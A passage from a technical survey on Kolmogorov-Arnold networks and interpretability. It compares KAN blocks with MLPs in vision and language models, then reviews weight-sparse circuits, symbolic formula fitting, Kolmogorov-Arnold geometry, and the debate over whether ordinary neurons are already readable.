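The denominator is never below 1, so the function cannot blow up. Most importantly, each layer's inputs are divided into eight groups, and the inputs in a group share a single function F. The edge from input i to output j computes w_ij · F(x_i), where only the weight w_ij is specific to that edge.

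This version scaled, and its three sizes reached 74.6%, 81.2% and 82.3%, compared with 72.2%, 79.8% and 81.8% for DeiT, a well-trained vision transformer with MLPs. Part of the gain comes from learning the nonlinear function, which doesn't require a KAN. In the smallest model, an MLP with a learnable ratio of polynomials as its nonlinear function scored 73.6%, against 72.7% with the usual GELU. The new layers were also somewhat slower. According to *FlashKAT* (2025), training still takes longer than for the same vision transformer with MLPs, and this has held back further research.

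The change that let the design scale also removed most of the distinct edge functions a reader could inspect. Yang and Wang point out that their layer is a set of functions followed by an ordinary weight matrix, and call it "a specialized MLP". A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million edges but only eight different shapes. Someone could plot all eight on one page, but the 2.4 million weights would still determine how the layer combines its inputs, as in an MLP.

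### KAN blocks in language models

Alves and Vicente tested this grouped design and several others on text. On the fish data, the spline KAN had a slightly higher loss than an ordinary MLP (0.2883 against 0.2770). It had fewer parameters (9.8 million against 11.6 million) but took almost twice as long to train and to generate text.

For a fairer comparison, they trained four designs on BabyLM, each with 13.8 million parameters and ten random seeds. Two were MLPs, one with the usual GELU function and one with SwiGLU, which multiplies two versions of its input together and is common in current language models. The other two belong to the KAN family in the same loose sense as the image model. They keep the MLP's weight matrices and learn a few functions for groups of nodes. One uses ratios of polynomials and the other uses Chebyshev polynomials.

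The main test, BLiMP, consists of 59,875 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, for example "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks". A supplement to BLiMP adds more pairs, and EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way. Guessing scores 50% on all three.

| Feed-forward block | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK |
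|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU MLP | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% |
| Grouped Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Grouped ratios of polynomials | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| GELU MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% | 49.8% |

The differences in loss are small but very reliable across seeds, and they did not carry over to the tests. The model using ratios of polynomials had the best BLiMP score, 0.7 points above the GELU MLP, but the GELU MLP scored higher on the supplement. All four models scored around chance on EWoK, so it cannot distinguish them. Alves and Vicente conclude that neither KAN-family design has a consistent advantage, but note that they did not run a formal test of equivalence.

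The spline KAN, whose 884,736 curves they audited, is not among these four. It scored about 59% on a smaller version of the BLiMP test, roughly four points below them, and its loss was clearly higher. As with images, the designs that kept up with MLPs have only a few learned functions per layer.

Those few functions are still slow to compute. The Chebyshev block needs about as much arithmetic as the MLP, but it ran 9.2 times slower on an Apple laptop chip and 5.5 times slower on an Nvidia graphics card. On the laptop, about 90% of the block's time went into evaluating the polynomials, for which the software had no fast built-in routine.

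Alves and Vicente also ran two larger tests, with a single run per design. One trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a tiny MLP on every edge in place of a spline. Its perplexity was 20.96, against 16.58 for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. The other compared models with 286 million parameters on web text. After 2,520 steps, the SwiGLU model needed 0.846 bits to encode each byte of new text, and the two models with ratios of polynomials needed 0.890 and 0.903. Training the better of these two for longer, with gentler settings, brought it to 0.862, but there was no equally long SwiGLU run.

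This last test shows how sensitive such comparisons are to the code. In the slides, Alves reports that the gap first appeared to be about 1.2%. The program had computed the denominator wrongly, and correcting it widened the gap. The paper omits all results from before the correction. Others can check much of the remaining work because ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026), a public collection of the trained models, includes the runs with finer grids and all 61 runs on BabyLM.

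Spline KANs have done much worse in a larger model. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Fourier Networks* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs in the smallest GPT-2 with spline KANs, which raised the number of parameters from 117 million to 478 million. On Wikipedia text the perplexity was 39,782, compared with 184.53 for the MLP version, and training took 304 hours instead of 21. Guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257, so the KAN had learned almost nothing. This looks like failed training rather than a limit on what a KAN can express, and better starting values might have prevented it. The MLP's score is also poor next to the 16.58 that Alves and Vicente obtained at a similar size. Zhang and colleagues' own design, which mixes GELU with waves of learned frequencies, did slightly better than the MLP, at 180.85.

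Researchers are still looking for replacements for these blocks. *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues, November 2026) states that KANs and other alternatives have not been shown to match MLPs across the range of language-model designs. Although the paper proposes a rival to KANs, the evidence here is consistent with its claim.

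### Tracing features back to polynomials

Even when all the curves in a KAN block are easy to read, they don't show what the block's inputs and outputs represent. To address this, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Adler, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) combines KAN blocks with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can often describe a feature in words, such as "positive mood", by looking at the texts that activate it.

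The method, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, replaces a transformer's feed-forward blocks with KAN layers made of polynomials, extracts features with sparse autoencoders, and traces each feature back to the polynomials that produce it. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, the KAN model had a validation loss of 2.89, nearly the same as a GPT-2 model with more parameters. In a case study, Adler and colleagues identify polynomials that handle sentiment and propose editing them to change the model's output.

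It makes sense to combine the two methods, because the autoencoder suggests what a quantity means and the polynomials show exactly how the block computes it. The block is built from polynomials by design, though, so finding them is not evidence that sentiment follows a simple law. Editing them is more informative because the test can fail. If changing the sentiment polynomials alters a story's mood and little else, while changing the same number of other polynomials does not have this effect, the identification is probably right. The labels come from the autoencoder, which also works on ordinary transformers. Adler and colleagues find that making its features sparser makes its reconstruction less accurate.

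### Why simple curves do not add up to a short formula

If every edge in the fish model matched a cubic perfectly, each block would have an exact but enormous formula. A cubic has four coefficients, but the constant terms merge at each node, which leaves about three numbers per edge. For 884,736 edges, that makes 2.7 million numbers, half as many as the splines had. Removing the least active quarter of the edges would leave 2 million. A KAN's formula for the knot data had about twenty constants and was already too complicated for anyone to recognise the slope in it.

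Substituting one block into the next makes the formula even longer. Each input to the second block includes a sum of 384 curves from the first, and the second block's edges cube that input. Cubing the sum gives about 9.5 million different products of three curves for just one of the 384 inputs. Liu and colleagues could write their curves inside one another because they had only three.

The feed-forward blocks are also only part of the model. Between them are attention and a normalisation step, which rescales all 384 numbers together. Neither consists of edge functions, so a formula for the blocks would not be a formula for the whole model.

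Another obstacle is that the inputs have no known meaning. In relativistic velocity addition, the inputs u and v are velocities, so a curve in u describes a function of velocity. In a language model, input 212 is one of 384 internal numbers that training arranged to lower the loss. Even a perfect cubic from input 212 to output 37 can't be interpreted until someone works out what the two numbers represent, and each may represent several things at once.

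The trained model may not reduce to a short formula. If its output depended mostly on a few curves, removing nearly all the others should do little harm. But removing the less active half raised the loss from 0.282 to 0.355 and still left 442,368 curves. This is not a strict test, since Alves and Vicente did not retrain the model after pruning it, and the penalties that pykan uses during training might have made it depend on fewer edges. Still, even a model that chats about life as a fish has to store facts about thousands of words and how they combine, and a short expression seems unlikely to capture them.

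Alves considers a complete audit infeasible at the width of the smallest GPT-2, where a block of this kind would have 589,824 edges. A more manageable project, which Alves lists as future work, is to find out which edges the model needs to talk like a fish and which it needs to produce ordinary sentences.

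## What any of this shows about ordinary transformers

Liu and colleagues distinguish designing readable networks from explaining ordinary ones. The distinction matters here because nearly all transformers in use are ordinary, and a formula taken from a KAN describes only that KAN. Applying it to an ordinary transformer requires some further link between the two networks.

Readable networks could become relevant to ordinary transformers in three ways. A readable design might work so well that developers adopt it in place of the ordinary one. Someone might convert a layer of an ordinary transformer into a readable form and measure how much performance the model loses. Or the structure of the readable network might also appear in ordinary networks without being built in.

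### Designs that could replace the ordinary one

KAN blocks are not close to replacing MLPs in language models, since the only ones that predicted text about as well as MLPs had just a few learned functions per layer. Another approach keeps ordinary weights but removes nearly all the connections.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took this approach at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron (a hidden node of a feed-forward block) then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

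Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze every other node at its average value. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense (ordinary) models that predicted code about equally well. When they froze only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed.

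The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. This description is complete and explains the circuit's parts in ordinary words, whereas the curves in a KAN block have no such explanation.

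These circuits are favourable examples, because Gao and colleagues chose the three they interpreted by hand for looking simple. Each still took about a day of a researcher's time. Making the weights sparser made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but the team could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

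*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights. Its automated method looks for a readable description of what each weight does and checks it on new text. Among the non-zero weights with a large effect on the model's loss, it found descriptions for up to 20–30% in the weight-sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones. Sparsity helps, but most of the important weights in the sparse models still have no description.

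Bilinear layers change the feed-forward block in a way that makes its formula simple. In a SwiGLU block, each hidden node multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, after passing one of them through the silu curve. A bilinear layer leaves out the silu. With input x, weight vectors w_j and v_j for hidden node j, and output weight u_j, one output is

y = Σ_j u_j (w_j · x)(v_j · x) = Σ_{a,b} Q_{ab} x_a x_b.

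Every output is therefore exactly a quadratic function of the inputs, and its coefficients Q follow from the weights without running any text through the model. With 384 inputs there are 73,920 different coefficients for each output. A standard result in linear algebra turns this into at most 384 squares:

y = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²,

where the e_i are directions at right angles to one another. For the product of two inputs, the result is ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, the same identity that lets a KAN multiply. If a few of the λ_i are much larger than the rest, a handful of squares describes the output well. If they are all of similar size, the reader is left with hundreds. The algebra does not decide between these cases, and each square still acts on a weighted sum of all the inputs, whose meaning someone has to work out.

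### Converting an ordinary layer

An MLP is easy to convert exactly into a KAN, but the result is no easier to understand, because the million or so weights remain as the slopes and heights of the curves. A useful conversion has to produce something simpler than the original while keeping the error small.

*KAN 2.0* includes a tree converter that accepts any trained network, not only a KAN. It draws a tree that shows which inputs the function combines first, and which of the results it combines next. Like the test for sums and products in the same paper, it relies on derivatives. Suppose x and y affect the output only through one intermediate quantity h, so that f(x, y, z) = g(h(x, y), z). The chain rule then gives

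(∂f/∂x)/(∂f/∂y) = (∂h/∂x)/(∂h/∂y),

and the right-hand side does not involve z. For f = (x² + y²)z, the slopes are 2xz and 2yz, and their ratio is x/y whatever z is. If the ratio measured on a trained network doesn't change with z, the converter can join x and y in one branch, and then apply the same kind of test to larger groups.

The tree doesn't show which function each branch computes, so a user still has to fit a formula to each one. It also shows what the network computes but not how, so two networks that multiply in different ways would give the same tree. For the feed-forward block of a language model, the tree would probably have no useful branches, since a typical hidden node mixes all 384 inputs and there is no reason to expect two of them to affect the output only through a shared quantity.

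Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, fitted formulas directly to the feed-forward blocks of a trained language model. Their program records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network and runs PySR's genetic search on them. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 28 layers, and each feed-forward block takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536.

No genetic search can handle 1,536 variables, so Tan and colleagues first compressed the data with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data varies most. They kept 32 directions for a block's input and 8 for its output. They then used PySR on 6,000 samples to find eight formulas, each with up to 32 variables, and replaced the whole block with them. They did this separately for each layer, ranked the layers by how much the replacement hurt the model, and then replaced them in that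 order, starting with the layer whose replacement did the least harm.

The table gives the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text from a starting value of 10.79. One comparison removes the blocks entirely, and the other keeps the original MLP but compresses the inputs and outputs in the same way.

| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression with the original MLP | Block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
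| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Replacing one block with formulas degrades performance by 0.44, while deleting the block degrades it by 0.57, so the formulas recover about a fifth of what the block contributed. When four or seven blocks are replaced, they recover about a third. The formulas capture some of what these blocks do but miss most of it.

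Tan and colleagues attribute the poor results to the compression, since the original MLP does about as badly when it works with compressed numbers. This holds for the first few layers, but by the seventh the MLP with compressed numbers does much worse than the formulas, and worse than removing the block. Perhaps the MLP does poorly on inputs unlike its training data, while a simple formula is less sensitive to them. If so, the comparison does not cleanly separate compression error from formula error.

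The ranking also favoured blocks the model can most easily do without, and the first seven replaced were all in the middle of the network. The same method failed at the start of the network, where formulas for the first layer raised the perplexity on the validation text by 107 and formulas for the second raised it by 1,982.

Tan and colleagues present the replacement as a way to make models faster, not as an explanation of what the blocks do. With one block replaced, the model ran 2.4% faster. They conclude that the versions with one to seven replaced blocks are among the best combinations of speed and perplexity for small open models, but their measurements support this only up to four. With five blocks replaced, Qwen processes 5,302 tokens a second at a perplexity of 14.21, while Llama-3.2-1B, another small open model, processes 6,048 at the same perplexity.

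The same program has recovered exact laws from other kinds of network. Tan and colleagues used it on a network that predicted how particles move, fitting formulas to the component that computes the effect of one particle on another. They got the true force law for each of four simulated systems, although the same search on the raw data failed. They attribute the success to the network's design, which allows only that component to represent the force. Without such constraints, they warn, a network may split one function across several components, in fragments that mean nothing on their own. An ordinary transformer has no component reserved for a particular quantity, so its blocks may well hold such fragments.

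They also fitted formulas to a language model's answers, where the variables do have a clear meaning. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct multiplied two three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁, the search chose

x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀).

The product term is correct, and Tan and colleagues take the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. For 484 × 726, the extra term subtracts about 165 from the correct answer of 351,384. It is hard to see why a language model would take the sine of 484 radians, so the term may only be a convenient fit to scattered mistakes. Either way, the formula describes the model's answers, which the model could have computed in many different ways.

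Gao and colleagues use "bridges" to connect the intermediate steps of two models. They train a weight-sparse model to imitate an already trained dense model, with a bridge between the two before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's and keeps only the largest values, and a decoder, which translates back. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards matching the dense model's output in hybrid runs, where the calculation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

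Matching the dense model at every bridge is much stricter than matching only its final answers. Because the two networks would have to agree after each step, this would exclude most cases in which they reach the same output in different ways. They could still carry out a single step differently, though, and a bridge is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it might do some of the computation that the sparse model appears to do. One could test for this by changing a quantity with a known meaning in the sparse model, such as the type of quotation mark, translating the change across the bridge, and checking whether the dense model then closes the string differently. Gao and colleagues call their results on existing dense models preliminary.

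### Structure that turns up in both

One of Gao and colleagues' circuits gives some evidence that sparse and dense models share structure. It determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give the same average as one among five, so the circuit can mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The sparse model failed on longer lists, as expected from the circuit, and so did dense models of similar ability.

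The prediction came from a readable network and held for ordinary, dense ones. No KAN formula has yet produced such a prediction for a transformer. The result is still only indirect evidence about how the dense models count, since they may use the same average or another method that also gets worse with length.

The closest thing to structure shared by KANs and ordinary networks is a pattern that Freedman and Mulligan looked for in ordinary MLPs (*Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, 2025). The pattern comes from the staircase-like inner functions of Kolmogorov's construction, not from the smooth curves of KANs. At almost any point, a slight change to the construction's two inputs leaves at least three of its five inner sums constant.

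To put this in numbers, they use the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row for each hidden node and one column for each input. Each entry shows how fast that node changes when that input changes. In the ideal construction with two inputs, the Jacobian at a typical point could be

| Node | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | b |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

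At another point, different rows are zero. Freedman and Mulligan also look at minors, the determinants of small square blocks of the table. A 2 × 2 minor measures how much the map from the inputs to two of the hidden nodes scales the area of a tiny square. The table above has ten such minors, one for each pair of rows, and only the one for nodes 1 and 3 is non-zero, with the value ab. So the ideal pattern has many zero rows and a single dominant minor.

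An MLP can come close to this because its nodes switch off. The row for node j is the slope of GELU at the node's input, multiplied by the node's weights. When that input is very negative, the slope is nearly zero, and so is the row. Which nodes are off depends on the MLP's inputs, as the flat steps do in Kolmogorov's construction.

Freedman and Mulligan trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 4 to 32 nodes on functions of three variables. The main one was sin(πx₁) · sin(πx₂) · sin(πx₃), and the other two were a linear function and pure random numbers. With 32 hidden nodes there are 4,960 ways to choose three, and each choice gives one 3 × 3 minor. They counted a minor as zero if it was unusually small compared with those of the untrained network, using a cut-off that about 3% would meet by chance. After training, 12.3% of the minors counted as zero for the product of sines, 3.7% for the linear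 function and 4.9% for the random numbers.

The remaining minors also became more unequal in size. The participation ratio measures this by dividing the sum of their sizes by the square root of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when only one minor is non-zero and √N when all N are the same size, so its square is roughly the number of minors that matter. For the product of sines, the ratio fell from 27.3 to 16.2 during training, so that number fell from about 740 to about 260, still far above the ideal of one. For the linear function, the ratio hardly changed.

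The pattern appeared when the task was neither too easy nor too hard, and it grew stronger as the network learned. Freedman and Mulligan also saw hints that penalising the pattern during training can stop a network from learning. But the pattern does not guarantee success. When they trained a network on random numbers, using the whole dataset at every step, it could not fit the data, yet the pattern was almost as strong as for the product of sines.

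Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025), in *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*, found the same signs in MLPs with two hidden layers that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The pattern appeared whether they computed minors from neighbouring pixels or from pixels at least 14 apart, half the width of the image. It was stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second, and stronger in wider networks, although all the networks reached about 98% accuracy. Training on shifted copies of the digits reduced the measured concentration by about 30%. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and did not test deep networks or networks with attention, so it does not yet extend to transformers.

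Comparing networks of different widths is difficult with the participation ratio, because its maximum depends on the number of minors. For 3 × 3 minors with three inputs, a ratio of 2 is the maximum with four hidden nodes but close to the minimum with 32. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, propose measures that run from 0, when all minors are the same size, to 1, when only one is non-zero. They treat the sizes of the minors as probabilities and measure how far these are from a uniform distribution. A parameter α sets how much weight the largest minors get. At α = 2, scaling the distance by its largest possible value gives

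1 − 2 log(PR)/log(N),

where PR is the participation ratio and N the number of minors. By this measure, training on the product of sines took Freedman and Mulligan's network from about 0.22 to about 0.34.

None of this leads to a formula. Kolmogorov's inner functions are the same for every f, so we can't tell from signs that a network resembles them which function it has learned. The measures also record only how many slopes are near zero and how unequal the minors are, not the function's values. Freedman and Mulligan call their analysis "blind to all large scale information".

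In another experiment, they rotated the three inputs before computing the product of sines. The original function splits into one curve per input, which is what a KAN needs for a short formula, but after a random rotation it generally no longer does. The share of zero minors and the participation ratio stayed about the same, so these measures cannot detect the kind of structure that formula extraction depends on.

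The KANs that yield formulas need not have this geometry. In the [2, 1, 1] network for exp(sin(πx) + y²), the single middle node has slopes π cos(πx) in x and 2y in y, which are almost never zero.

### The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

All of this work assumes that ordinary networks are hard to read as they are. The usual explanation is that their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron. If so, researchers have to untangle the network, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before they can explain it. In late 2026, several groups disputed this.

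In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons make sense on their own. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

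Cammarata explains the difference partly by better tools and partly by a different interpretation of the messy cases. During training, neurons often start with one job and take on related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think them unrelated. He also retrained InceptionV1, an image network that was a standard example of unreadable neurons, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version.

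The estimate for Qwen3 comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The estimate also depends on which activations one considers weak enough to ignore and how broadly one defines a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone stricter might count those as separate jobs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, by examining what neurons add to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the token "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at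 once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and in most layers a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for related concepts.

This claim is narrower than saying that each neuron has one job, since a neuron could still contribute different things in different texts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Chosen neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

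Readable neurons help less if a model uses thousands of them for every word. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. When they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token in parts of the model, the loss rose by just 2.9%.

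A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the number needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Following a single prediction would therefore mean reading about more neurons in a larger model, even if every neuron had a clear description.

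A description such as "adds John" is also a different kind of result from the formulas that KANs are meant to provide. Researchers always knew the formula of an ordinary neuron, but not what its inputs and outputs stand for, and the curves in a KAN block leave that question open too. Researchers who study neurons are trying to answer it for the transformers people already use.

Naming the neurons does not settle how to read the weights between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, hold the standard view that neurons are polysemantic, but their warning about these weights applies to any set of readable parts. All the parts of a transformer communicate through the same limited list of numbers per token, so two parts can have a large weight between them by accident. If they are never active on the same text, the weight does nothing.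 The model's exact formula would still have to include it, and one could learn that it is irrelevant only by running text through the model.
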